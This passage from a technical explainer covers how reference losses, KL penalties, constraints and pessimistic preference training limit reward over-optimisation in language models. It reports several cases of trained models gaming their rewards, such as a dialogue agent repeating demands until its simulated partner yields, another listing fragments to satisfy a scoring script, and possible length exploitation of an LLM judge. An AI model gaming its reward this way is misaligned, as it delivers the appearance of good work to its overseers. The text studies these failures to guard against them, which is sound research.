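| Fixed μ with token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

The decaying weight did better than two-stage training on all three competitions but was 8 points worse on MMLU-Pro. An engineer who looked only at mathematics scores would miss that difference. The model also copied the long-winded style of the demonstrations, which averaged 6,132 tokens. Fixed values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 for μ did worse than the decay, but Zhang and colleagues compared them by training reward, which is the proxy.

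The best version overall kept μ at 0.1 and multiplied each reference token's loss by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the policy gives that token. This reduces the influence of tokens with very high or very low probability. The weighting helps a model learn from an unfamiliar style, but it would make the reference loss a weaker guard against gaming. If gaming lowered a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the token's weight would fall from 0.25 to 0.001, so the reference loss would weaken most where the policy had moved furthest.

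Zhang and colleagues also tested a weight that responds to the reward:

μ = max(0, τ − average reward)

They used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with 500 demonstrations and 5,000 other tasks. With the threshold τ at 0.5, accuracy was 78.1 per cent, compared with 77.6 for the decaying schedule and 77.1 for reward alone. With τ at 0.7, accuracy fell to 75.6, so the rule replaces one setting that needs tuning with another. The rule also assumes that a high reward means good work. If a policy raised its average reward from 0.3 to 0.6 by exploiting a flaw, μ would fall from 0.2 to zero and the demonstrations would stop influencing the policy.

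#### Learning the weight from held-out problems

He, Feng and Li (2025), in *AMFT*, use the same mixed loss but update μ during training:

μ_next = μ + η_μ · ∂U/∂μ + η_H · (H* − H), kept within fixed limits

U is the average reward on held-out problems. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about its next token, and H* is the entropy after a short period of supervised training. The constants η_μ and η_H set how fast each signal changes μ. He and colleagues estimate ∂U/∂μ by looking one training step ahead, which gives

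∂U/∂μ ≈ η · ∇U · (g_down − g_ref)

where η is the model's learning rate. The result is positive, and raises μ, when a step on the demonstrations would increase the held-out reward by more than a step on the reward itself.

Measuring U on held-out problems helps against overfitting, but U uses the same reward as training. If a trick for gaming this reward also works on new problems, steps that reinforce it raise U, and the controller lowers μ. The controller therefore sets the weight based on the proxy reward throughout training.

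He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 500 steps, and it averaged 61.3 per cent on five mathematics tests and 63.3 per cent on three tests of other subjects. Removing the controller's ∂U/∂μ term lowered these averages to 57.0 and 60.5, and removing its entropy term lowered them to 55.0 and 57.5. These ablations test parts of the controller but do not compare it with a tuned fixed weight.

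How the weight should respond to entropy is also unsettled. He and colleagues write that high entropy should raise μ to stabilise the policy, but their published formula lowers it. *SRFT* deliberately reduces the influence of demonstrations when entropy is high, using a weight of 0.5 · exp(−H), which falls from 0.5 when the policy is certain to about 0.18 at an entropy of 1 nat. Replacing this with a fixed weight of 1 lowered the average mathematics score by 4 points. But the fixed weight was always at least twice as large as the adaptive one, so the drop may be due to its size.

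#### Corrected baselines

The advantage of these methods over two-stage training may come largely from weak baselines. Limozin and colleagues repeated the two-stage procedure with corrected software, using the same starting model and mathematics problems as *SRFT* and *AMFT*. The table shows average scores over the same five mathematics tests.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
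| Two stages, as reported in *SRFT* | 54.5 | 54.6 |
| Entropy-based weights, *SRFT* | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| Learned weight, He and colleagues | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Two stages, Limozin and colleagues | 62.5 | 59.9 |

The corrected procedure has the highest mathematics score, but the studies used different grading software, so a gap of about a point means little. The adaptive methods still lead on other subjects. Besides the bugs, Limozin and colleagues point to the supervised baseline in *SRFT*, which used a tenth of the learning rate used in other studies.

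Two-stage training is the simplest schedule, setting μ to 1 and then to 0. It works well here because the supervised stage teaches the model to solve many of the problems before reinforcement learning begins. Cutting reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50, with a higher learning rate, lowered the average score on six mathematics tests only slightly, from 57.0 to 55.6. If the reward were less reliable, such a short second stage would also give the model less time to over-optimise it. Limozin and colleagues did not test CHORD or *AMFT*'s method, and they note that mixing the losses after a proper supervised stage might bring further gains.

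All these studies measured accuracy, and none tested for gaming. Most of their rewards depend on answers that a program can check, which leaves relatively little to exploit. Zhang and colleagues also trained on medical questions, where another language model judged the answers. The model trained with their decaying weight scored 80.6, compared with 76.8 for the model trained on reward alone. But its answers averaged 1,395 tokens, compared with 685 for the reward-only model and 550 for the demonstrations. The extra length could be useful medical detail, or the model could be exploiting a judge that prefers long answers. Ratings by doctors would help tell these apart, but the researchers report only the judge's scores.

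## Treating the reference loss as a constraint

With λ at 0.1, the forecaster in the last version of the warehouse predicts 60 crates. If an accountant switches the profit formula from dollars to cents, the same λ counts for a hundredth of what it did, and the forecast rises to 79.4. Engineers can avoid this by limiting how high the reference loss may go, instead of choosing how much it counts:

minimise L_down(θ) subject to L_ref(θ) ≤ ε

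The limit ε has the units of the reference loss. If the owners allow the mean squared gap to exceed its minimum by at most 100, the forecast must stay between 40 and 60 crates. Under the formula, profit rises with each extra crate up to 80, so training ends at 60 whether profit is measured in dollars or cents.

### Dual ascent

Ordinary gradient descent has no way of respecting a limit like this. Engineers usually turn the problem back into a weighted sum, called the Lagrangian, whose weight changes during training:

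L_down(θ) + μ · (L_ref(θ) − ε)

The Lagrange multiplier μ does the work of λ, but nobody has to choose its final value. After each update of θ, the code also updates μ by a method called dual ascent:

μ ← max(0, μ + η_dual · (L_ref(θ) − ε))

The multiplier rises while the reference loss is over the limit and falls while it is under. It can't go below zero because a negative weight would push the reference loss up.

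In the earlier one-parameter example, the proxy reward is θ, the reference loss is θ²/2, and the true value peaks at θ = 1. Here ε is 0.5, the dual step η_dual is 0.2, and μ starts at 0.5. We assume training finds the best θ for each μ, which is 1/μ.

| Updates of μ | μ | θ | Reference loss | Amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.781 | 0.281 |
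| 2 | 0.856 | 1.168 | 0.682 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.893 | 1.120 | 0.627 | 0.127 |

Both μ and θ converge to 1, and near the end each update closes about a fifth of the remaining gap. If the designers double the reward to 2θ, θ reaches 2 under a fixed weight of 1, and the true value there is zero. If they use dual ascent instead, μ rises to 2 and θ still ends at 1.

The final multiplier also shows about how much the computed profit would rise for each unit increase in the limit. In the warehouse example it is 0.1, so raising the limit on the squared gap by 10 would add about 1 to the computed profit.

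Some methods for language models state a limit but never use it. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both derive a Lagrangian and then fix the multiplier μ by hand. With μ fixed, the limit ε appears only in the constant term μ · ε, which has no effect on training. In the one-parameter example, fixing μ at 0.5 gives θ = 2 for any ε.

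*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) lets the multiplier change during training. It trains a language model to be helpful, with a limit on a score for harmful answers. Starting from a model trained with a fixed multiplier of 2, the method needed only 20 more steps of 16 examples each. The multiplier rose while the harm score was over the limit and then fell. Looser limits gave models that were more helpful but also more harmful, so someone still has to choose the limit.

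### When a weight and a limit give the same component

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that if both losses are convex, the solution of the constrained problem also minimises a weighted sum of them, with λ equal to the final multiplier. At a solution where the limit binds, the two gradients balance, so the gradient of the weighted sum is zero, and a point with zero gradient on a convex function is a minimum. The warehouse example is convex, and a limit of 100 and a weight of 0.1 both lead to 60 crates.

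Neural networks rarely have convex losses. Without convexity, a weighted sum can miss a good compromise, as the component with three versions in the previous section showed. Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth example. The downstream loss is cos x and the reference loss is sin x, with x between 0 and π/2, so increasing x lowers the downstream loss and raises the reference loss. With a limit of 0.5 on the reference loss, the best choice is x = π/6, where the downstream loss is about 0.87.

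Minimizing the sum cos x + λ sin x with a fixed weight λ never leads to π/6. The sum rises and then falls between 0 and π/2, so its lowest point is always at one end. When λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the reference loss is 1, twice the limit. When λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the reference loss is zero but the downstream loss is at its maximum. Even the correct multiplier, about 0.58, fails as a fixed weight, because it makes π/6 the highest point of the sum.

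Plain dual ascent fails on this problem too, because x either swings around the solution or gets stuck at an end. Ramirez and colleagues therefore added to the multiplier a term proportional to the current violation, as PI controllers do in control engineering. This is equivalent to adding (k/2)(sin x − 0.5)² to the Lagrangian. With k above about 1.5, the extra term makes the sum curve upwards enough for π/6 to become a minimum. With this damping, the method found the right x at every limit they tried.

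Engineers can't easily tell whether a real trade-off curve has such a bulge. To check, they would have to find the best components around the limit, which would already solve the constrained problem.

### The case for constraints and the case for penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should state a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint, and their experiments mostly concern how much tuning is needed. In one, they trained a linear classifier on 400 points, split evenly between two classes, and required its average predicted probability for class "0" to be at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and as dual step sizes. Fifteen of the dual step sizes gave an average of 70 per cent, with an accuracy of 84 per cent. None of the fixed weights did, and the closest gave an average of 75 per cent with an accuracy of 74 per cent.

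The correct multiplier was 1.83, which falls between two neighbouring grid values, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a suitable weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a dual step is easier to choose than a fixed weight, but weak evidence that no fixed weight would work.

In their other experiment, a network for recognising handwritten digits could keep at most half of its connections. Finding a suitable weight by repeatedly halving the search range took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one. They write that too large a weight reduces performance, but their results barely show this, since training accuracy was 99.97 per cent with either a quarter or 84.5 per cent of the connections left. Updating the multiplier lengthened a run by 1.6 per cent here and by 5.2 per cent in the classifier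 experiment.

They also argue that a constraint makes engineers more accountable. Lowering the weight λ from 1 to 0.5 relaxes the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning. Raising the limit ε relaxes it openly, and anyone can check whether the finished model meets the stated limit.

The same paper recommends penalties over constraints for preferences, for regularisers, and for proxies with no clear threshold. Many reference losses fit these criteria. For example, engineers track a chatbot's loss on web text because it is a proxy for abilities they care about, so a strict limit of 2.05 nats would be arbitrary. Fixed penalties are also simpler to implement and often work well enough. A model that meets its limit on the training data may also exceed it on new data, although Ramirez and colleagues point out that penalties have the same weakness.

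### Choosing the limit

The starting model's own loss is a natural reference point for ε. If that loss is 2.00 nats per token on held-out reference text, a limit of 2.05 lets perplexity rise by about 5 per cent. But the training code has to apply the limit to the same kind of examples used to set it. If the model has already trained on the reference examples, its loss on them may be only 1.80, so a limit of 2.05 on those examples would allow a rise of 0.25, five times what was intended.

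A single limit on the average loss protects rare skills as poorly as a single weight does. Engineers can instead set a separate limit and multiplier for each kind of text, such as translations, code and reading exercises. If the loss on translations exceeds its limit, only the translation multiplier rises.

Designers can use past runs to see how much reward they would give up under each limit. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) proposes a curve for this, based on the perplexity and reward at every checkpoint of a run. For each perplexity limit, the curve shows the best reward among the checkpoints within that limit.

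The paper used the same bargaining game as Lewis and colleagues. A model that learned to choose individual words raised its score from 3.75 to 7.61, but its perplexity on human dialogues rose from 5.23 to 8.23. It had learned to ask for the hat and the ball several times, because its simulated partner then gave in, and by the end it was using only five different messages. Another model learned only which abstract action to take, while a frozen decoder produced the wording. It scored 7.27, its perplexity rose from 5.35 to 6.14, and it used 202 different messages.

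The reference loss rose by 0.45 nats for the word-level model and by 0.14 nats for the one with the frozen decoder. A limit of 0.2 nats above the starting loss would have excluded the finished word-level model and accepted the other, whose reward was 0.34 points lower. But an engineer could only tell that 0.2 was a good limit after finishing both runs and reading the messages.

On a second task, answering travellers' questions, reinforcement learning without a reference loss raised the word-level model's success rate from 61 to 79 per cent, but also raised its perplexity from 3.98 to 17.11. The model had learned to list train numbers, days and places in no sensible order, which satisfied the scoring script. Mixing in one supervised update for every 100 reinforcement-learning updates brought back normal sentences but limited the reward.

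Developers can also apply a limit after training by discarding runs that exceed it. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because runs with large values had tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

### The adaptive KL controller

Language-model developers first used this kind of feedback on the KL penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on a reward model and found that runs with the same coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. This made the runs hard to compare, so for some experiments they picked a target distance and adjusted β to reach it:

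e = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

In one set of runs the target was 8 nats. If the measured divergence is 12 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the rule caps at 0.2, so β grows by 2 per cent. If the divergence is 7.2 nats, β shrinks by 1 per cent.

Dual ascent adds to the multiplier, while this controller multiplies it, so the controller works better when β starts at the wrong order of magnitude. It is still slow, because β needs at least 233 updates to grow a hundredfold, and the policy can change a lot in that time. The controller also pushes the KL divergence up to a target instead of only keeping it below a ceiling. If a policy stays at 4 nats, below the target, its penalty keeps shrinking until the divergence rises. Engineers could use the same rule for a reference loss by replacing the KL divergence with the rise in that loss since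 the start of training.

Lambert traces the idea back to an early version of PPO, which doubled or halved β to stay near a target, and notes that developers who still use the penalty have gone back to small fixed coefficients. TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive controller, and the code from Lambert's own group uses a fixed β of 0.05.

### How limits fail

A limit may be impossible to meet. In the warehouse, demand varies so much from day to day that a forecaster with no other information cannot bring its mean squared error below 850. If the owners set the limit at 800 and the dual step at 0.001, μ keeps growing indefinitely, by at least 0.05 with every update. The forecast approaches 50, and the profit formula gradually loses all influence. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for this endless growth as a sign that no component can satisfy the constraint.

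A dual step that is too large causes oscillation. In the one-parameter example, a step of 3 instead of 0.2 takes μ from 0.5 to 5 in one update, and θ drops from 2 to 0.2. The values never settle because, near the solution, each update overshoots and leaves an error twice as large in the opposite direction. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a related failure of the adaptive KL controller. In its PPO runs, the reward began to fall midway through training. The policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term dominated the reward.

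Another problem is that the code estimates the reference loss from a small batch, so the estimate is noisy. If the true loss is just under the limit, some batches will put the estimate over it and raise μ. Low estimates cannot lower μ below zero, so μ stays positive on average and holds the component back unnecessarily. Larger reference batches or a smaller dual step reduce this effect.

#### Spending the slack on gaming

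Even when dual ascent works perfectly, a limit says nothing about how the component may use its slack. Suppose a component has two adjustable parameters. Raising a improves its work, and raising b exploits a flaw that pays three times as well:

proxy reward: a + 3b

true value: a − b

reference loss: (a² + b²)/2, with a limit of 0.5

The highest reward within the limit is at a = 0.32 and b = 0.95, where the true value is −0.63. Nine tenths of the permitted reference loss has gone on the exploit. A limit a hundred times tighter makes a and b ten times smaller but leaves their ratio at one to three, and so does any fixed weight. Both forms of the guard control how far the component moves, and the reward and the reference data together determine the direction. (An exploit that leaves the reference loss unchanged does not use any slack.)

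A limit can also be more permissive than a weight. Suppose a reward is mostly noise and its useful part is only 0.1θ in the one-parameter example. A fixed weight of 1 stops θ at 0.1. Under the constraint, μ falls to 0.1 and θ reaches 1, so the component moves as far as the limit allows for a signal that hardly justifies it.

Ziegler and colleagues saw something like gaming despite a KL penalty. Their summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and human judges rated these summaries highly. The researchers suspected that the judges were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copied sentences are fluent and fairly probable under a language model, so a penalty on drift does little to discourage them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) concludes from earlier experiments that a KL term alone does not prevent reward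 hacking.

### Projecting the gradient

Engineers can check each update against the reference data before applying it, instead of adjusting a multiplier over many updates. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) does this for networks that learn one task after another. Its method, GEM, stores some examples of every old task and requires that the loss on them never exceed its value just before the current task began. The starting model's loss thus serves as ε, with no allowance for an increase.

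For a small step, the requirement reduces to a condition on the gradients. If the dot product of g_down and g_ref is zero or positive, lowering the new loss does not raise the old one, and GEM leaves the update alone. If the dot product is negative, it replaces g_down with the nearest gradient that does no harm. With one old task, this is

g = g_down − (g_down · g_ref / |g_ref|²) · g_ref

If g_down = (3, 1) and g_ref = (−1, 1), their dot product is −2 and the squared length of g_ref is 2. The formula therefore adds g_ref to g_down with a weight of 1, giving (2, 2), which is at right angles to g_ref. The projection is a weighted sum whose weight the code recalculates at every step. The weight doubles if the reward doubles, and it is zero when the losses do not conflict.

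Lopez-Paz and Ranzato object to adding the loss on the stored examples to the training loss because the network would overfit to those examples. With a weighted sum, training keeps lowering the reference loss for as long as it can, even if the reference set contains only a few hundred examples. A constraint allows that loss to fall but does not require it to. They did not test the plain sum, so their experiments do not show how serious the overfitting would have been.

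In one experiment, networks learned to read digits rotated to 20 angles, with 1,000 images for each. After five passes through each task's data, an ordinary network averaged 43 per cent accuracy over the 20 tasks, because it had forgotten most of the early ones. GEM averaged 89 per cent, as good as a network that saw all the tasks shuffled together. When sorting photographs into 100 categories, GEM averaged 49 per cent with 200 stored examples and 65 per cent with 5,120. GEM is slower to train because it needs a gradient for every old task at each step. One pass through the rotated digits took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for the ordinary network.

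These results concern forgetting on tasks with correct labels. As a guard against gaming, the projection prevents further damage but does not undo past damage, which dual ascent can do. In the one-parameter example at θ = 4, the projection removes the whole update, so θ stays at 4, as it did under gradient balancing. Dual ascent with a limit of 0.5 would bring it back to 1. GEM can add a small constant to the computed weight, which biases updates towards lowering the old losses. Its check is exact only for very small steps, so slight increases in those losses can accumulate over a long run.

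### Setting a target for the reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put the constraint on the proxy. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two scores. METEOR measures word overlap with the line a person wrote, counting synonyms as matches. The other score measures whether the two lines have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

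They first trained policies on each of the two scores alone and tracked an evaluation score, an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety. The evaluation score rose at first and then fell. They call the training score's value at this peak the proxy point. When they considered the two training scores together, the best pair of values differed from the separate proxy points because the scores are correlated.

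They then compared several objectives. The two best minimised the KL divergence from the original model while constraining both scores. One required each score to be at least as high as its proxy point, and the other required an exact match. Both beat ordinary PPO with tuned fixed weights on the evaluation score, and the exact version finished slightly ahead. It also held up better when training ran three times as long. Maximising the scores while keeping them below their proxy points worked less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

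The thresholds had to be accurate. Performance levelled off too early when they were set 10 per cent lower. When they were set 10 per cent higher, the policy could not reach them, so the KL term had no influence on training and the policy over-optimised the scores. Moskovitz and colleagues also needed several adjustments to keep the multipliers stable, such as confining them to a fixed range and using little momentum in their updates.

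Stopping at a target removes the incentive to use up all the slack, because once the scores reach their proxy points, any further improvement has to come from moving closer to the original model. But it doesn't change the direction in which the model moves. In the example with a and b, the change that earns a given reward with the smallest reference loss still has three units of b for each unit of a. The target also depends on the units of the reward, so doubling the reward means doubling the target, while a limit on the reference loss can stay the same.

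Finding the proxy points requires some access to the true aim. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find them and ten more to tune the fixed weights of ordinary PPO. Another version searched for the thresholds during a single longer run and did well, but it still needed repeated queries to the evaluation score. That score was computed automatically, so the study does not show whether people would have preferred the constrained policies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and finds the proxy point with a second model that stands in for human judgement.

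### Limits on forecasting error

Decision-focused learning seems a natural place to limit the reference loss, because squared error is easy to interpret and other people may use the same forecasts. But researchers in the field have mostly combined losses using a weight, even when the decision itself has constraints. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) studies problems such as packing a bag with items of unknown weight. If the forecasts are too low, the chosen items may not fit, and if they are too high, valuable items are left out. The researchers train on a weighted average of two losses, one for each kind of mistake, and users set the balance with a single number according to which mistake they mind more. The method does not limit the error of the forecast weights, although the bag's capacity is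 a hard limit.

PEAR, the projection method of Lee and colleagues, resembles GEM, but it filters the prediction error by its effect on the decision, while GEM would filter the regret gradient by its effect on the predictions. A limit on squared error would bound the errors that PEAR filters out.

For the company choosing between two suppliers, a limit of 0.5 on the mean squared error would rule out the forecasts of 5 and 20 but allow 10.4 and 10.6, which lead to the right order. But if the forecaster could produce only 5 and 20 or the original 10.9 and 10.8, the limit would leave only 10.9 and 10.8, with a regret of 1. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who else needs the forecasts. In the warehouse example, if the manager who hires drivers can cope with a forecast ten crates too high, the owners have a reason to set the limit at 100. If the manager needs a more accurate forecast, training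 a separate forecaster only on accuracy may be simpler than setting any limit.

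## When a likelihood term provably limits over-optimisation

The evidence so far that a reference loss limits gaming has come from experiments, but there is also a proof for language models trained on a fixed set of human preferences. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a method that allows for errors in the reward amounts to ordinary preference training plus a likelihood term.

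### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Suppose people have compared two answers to a question, A and B, thousands of times and preferred A 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point. They never saw a third answer, C. A reward function that puts C three points above A fits these data exactly as well as one that puts it three points below. If the reward model happens to put C above A, the policy will learn to answer C.

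Liu and colleagues instead look for the policy that does best under the reward function least favourable to it:

max over π, min over r: η · ( E[r(y)] − E[r(y_base)] − β · KL ) + L_pref(r)

Here y is an answer from the policy π, and y_base is an answer from a fixed baseline policy. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. L_pref is the average negative log-likelihood of the human choices, so it is high for reward functions that contradict the data. The formula subtracts the baseline's reward because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

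If the baseline always answers A, a policy that always answers C could be three points better or three points worse, so its worst case is −3. A policy that answers A scores zero either way and is the safer choice.

The coefficient η sets how pessimistic the method is. Suppose the policy answers A and the baseline answers B. With η at 0.005, the worst-case reward function still scores A 0.97 points above B, because a smaller gap would fit the human choices worse. With η at 0.5, it scores A 1.2 points below B, so the method would disregard a clear preference for A.

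This kind of pessimism is standard in reinforcement learning from fixed data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that can collect new data should be optimistic about uncertain actions, because it learns from trying them. With fixed data, the agent never finds out that its optimism was wrong.

### From the worst case to a likelihood term

Searching for the worst reward function for every possible policy is impractical with a language model. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order, finding the best policy for each reward function and then minimising over reward functions. For a given r, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

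π_r(y) = π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π_r(y) / π_start(y)) + β · log Z

The best policy's reward minus its KL penalty is exactly β · log Z. When the baseline's reward is subtracted, log Z cancels. What remains, apart from a constant, is −β times the average log-probability that π_r gives to the baseline's answers. Log Z also cancels in L_pref, which turns into the loss used in DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on pairs of answers. The whole problem becomes

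minimise L_DPO(θ) + ηβ · E[−log π_θ(y_base)]

The second term is a reference loss with λ = ηβ. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). In their experiments, the baseline's answers are the preferred answers in the preference data, so the term needs no extra data. It also adds almost no computation, because DPO already calculates those log-probabilities.

In the paper's smallest example, the data contain a single comparison, in which A beat B. The policy starts with probabilities of 45 per cent for A, 45 for B and 10 for C, which is the worst answer. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so it is as low as possible once B's probability reaches zero, even if the policy then answers C half the time. The likelihood term prevents this by pushing A's probability towards 100 per cent.

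Let s be the probability, under the policy's implied rewards, that the rejected answer beats the preferred one. DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer with weight βs and lowers that of the rejected answer with the same weight. The likelihood term adds βη to the weight on the preferred answer. At the start s is 0.5, so an η of 0.005 adds only 1 per cent. Once s has fallen to 0.005, the likelihood term contributes as much to that weight as DPO does. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that a likelihood term with a fixed weight increasingly dominates training, which can lead to overfitting.

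### The guarantee and its coverage condition

The theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy that the data cover. With high probability, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of the other's by at most

[ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL ] / (4√N)

N is the number of comparisons and R the largest possible reward, with zero as the smallest. The term ι grows slowly with the variety of reward functions under consideration, and KL is the other policy's divergence from the starting model. C measures coverage:

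C = largest value of (average error in the policy's advantage over the baseline) / (root-mean-square error on the comparisons in the data)

The maximum runs over all the reward functions under consideration, and only errors that underrate the competing policy count. Suppose the competing policy always answers C, the baseline always answers A, and 1 per cent of the data compare these two answers. A reward function whose only error is to underrate C by one point has an average error of 1 on the policy and a root-mean-square error of √0.01, or 0.1, on the data, so the coverage coefficient is 10. If no comparison involves C, the error on the data is zero, the coefficient is infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee about how the trained policy compares with one that answers C.

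The data need to cover only the policy used for comparison. A method that trusts its fitted reward needs coverage of every policy it might choose, because a single overrated answer can lead it to choose badly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, under pessimism, the error bound depends only on how far the method underestimates the best policy. The drawback is that the method may pass over an excellent answer that nobody has judged.

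The proof also needs several other conditions:

- Human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference in true reward sets the odds of preferring one answer.
- The true reward function is among those under consideration.
- Training finds the exact optimum.
- For the version with the likelihood term, the set of reward functions is convex or close enough to convex for the reversal of order to be valid.

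The bound is very loose in practice. With 60,000 comparisons, C = 1, ι = 3 and the KL term left out, it is 0.21 when rewards range from 0 to 1, but about 335 when they range from 0 to 5, although no policy can then fall short by more than 5. The theorem is more useful for showing how the risk depends on coverage and data than for certifying a particular model.

It also gives a formula for the weight. Both η and β shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so λ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and ten times as many comparisons need a tenth of the weight. This makes sense if more data make the estimate of the true reward more accurate. In the example with 60,000 comparisons, the formula gives an η of about 0.004 when R is 1, but 0.000003 when R is 5. Engineers don't know R or ι for a real reward, so they still have to tune the weight.

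A further result extends the bound to prompts that are more common in use than in training, multiplying it by the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If translation requests make up 1 per cent of the training prompts and 20 per cent of those in use, the factor is at least 20. To check their own prompts, Liu and colleagues plotted the training and test sets in two dimensions and found that they overlapped. But each prompt's position originally had 1,536 dimensions, so the overlap is weak evidence about the largest ratio.

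### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues trained two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. One was based on Mistral and was trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 60,000 prompts. The other was based on Gemma and was trained on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. For each, they compared RPO with DPO under the same settings and chose η = 0.005 using held-out data.

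GPT-4 judged all the answers in the table. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score is the percentage of 805 questions on which the judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's, adjusted for answer length. The last column gives the win rate against the starting model on 150 prompts from the same source as the training data.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Wins against start |
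|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Starting model | 5.09 | 7.19 | – |
| Mistral | DPO | 7.28 | 21.15 | 77.3 |
| Mistral | RPO | 7.38 | 23.28 | 79.0 |
| Gemma | Starting model | 7.27 | 8.35 | – |
| Gemma | DPO | 7.69 | 15.36 | 67.3 |
| Gemma | RPO | 7.92 | 15.51 | 71.7 |

RPO leads in every column, but by small margins. In direct comparisons on the 150 prompts, it beat DPO 56 per cent of the time with Mistral and 54 per cent with Gemma. Each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither result differs clearly from a tie. The training settings list only one random seed. On school mathematics problems, a Gemma version that averaged the likelihood term over tokens scored 49.9 per cent, compared with 45.3 for DPO. The methods tied on one of the two coding tests.

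These are win rates and test scores of finished models. A direct test of over-optimisation would track an independent measure of quality during training, to see whether it peaks and then falls under DPO but not under RPO. The researchers came closest to this by tracking the log-probability of the preferred answers, which dropped much further under DPO. They regard that drop as a consequence of over-optimisation.

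It is weak evidence, because the likelihood term directly trains the quantity they tracked. The drop may not indicate a fault either. *MaPPO* (2025) reports an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. The change in log-probability, averaged over the starting model's own answers, equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative for any policy that differs from the starting model. To the extent that the preferred answers resemble the starting model's, they will become less likely even if the policy is improving.

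### A counterexample to the practical version

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object to the step that turns the worst-case method into DPO plus a likelihood term, though they do not dispute that method's guarantee. Reversing the order is valid if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members, but they point out that a set of neural networks need not be convex.

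The counterexample has one safe answer worth 0.5 and two rare answers, X and Y. One reward function assigns 1 to X and 0 to Y, and the other reverses these values. Rare answers are so scarce in the data that at least 6 per cent of datasets contain neither X nor Y. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the likelihood term can't separate them either, because it has the same value for both resulting policies.

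If the first function is true, training may still settle on the second. With 1,000 comparisons and β at 0.05, the resulting policy gives the worthless answer Y about 96 per cent of the time, whatever the weight on the likelihood term. The original worst-case method would choose the safe answer, since either rare answer might be worth nothing. The version with the likelihood term would also choose the safe answer if the set included the average of the two functions, in which X and Y are both worth 0.5.

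This counterexample shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for reward functions in general, though it depends on a set of only two functions and a tie that training breaks the wrong way. A large network can probably represent something close to the average of two reward functions. It is still unknown whether that is close enough for the guarantee to hold approximately, and the small gains in the experiments don't settle the question.

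Huang and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on the average ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's. The starting model gives Y a probability of 1 in 2,000, so a policy that always answers Y has a ratio of 2,000 but a KL divergence of 7.6 nats. The new penalty is therefore far larger for such a policy, and their proof does not require convexity.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues object in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) that both guarantees need access to the policy that generated the data, or to another policy that the data cover well. Many of UltraFeedback's answers come from proprietary models whose probabilities are unavailable. The objection seems stronger against Huang and colleagues' penalty, which uses those probabilities, than against the likelihood term, which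 needs only sample answers.

Barla and colleagues instead train several models on separate parts of the preference data and favour answers that have a reasonable probability under all of them. They prove a guarantee for finite sets of prompts and answers and report better results than DPO on models with up to 34 billion parameters.

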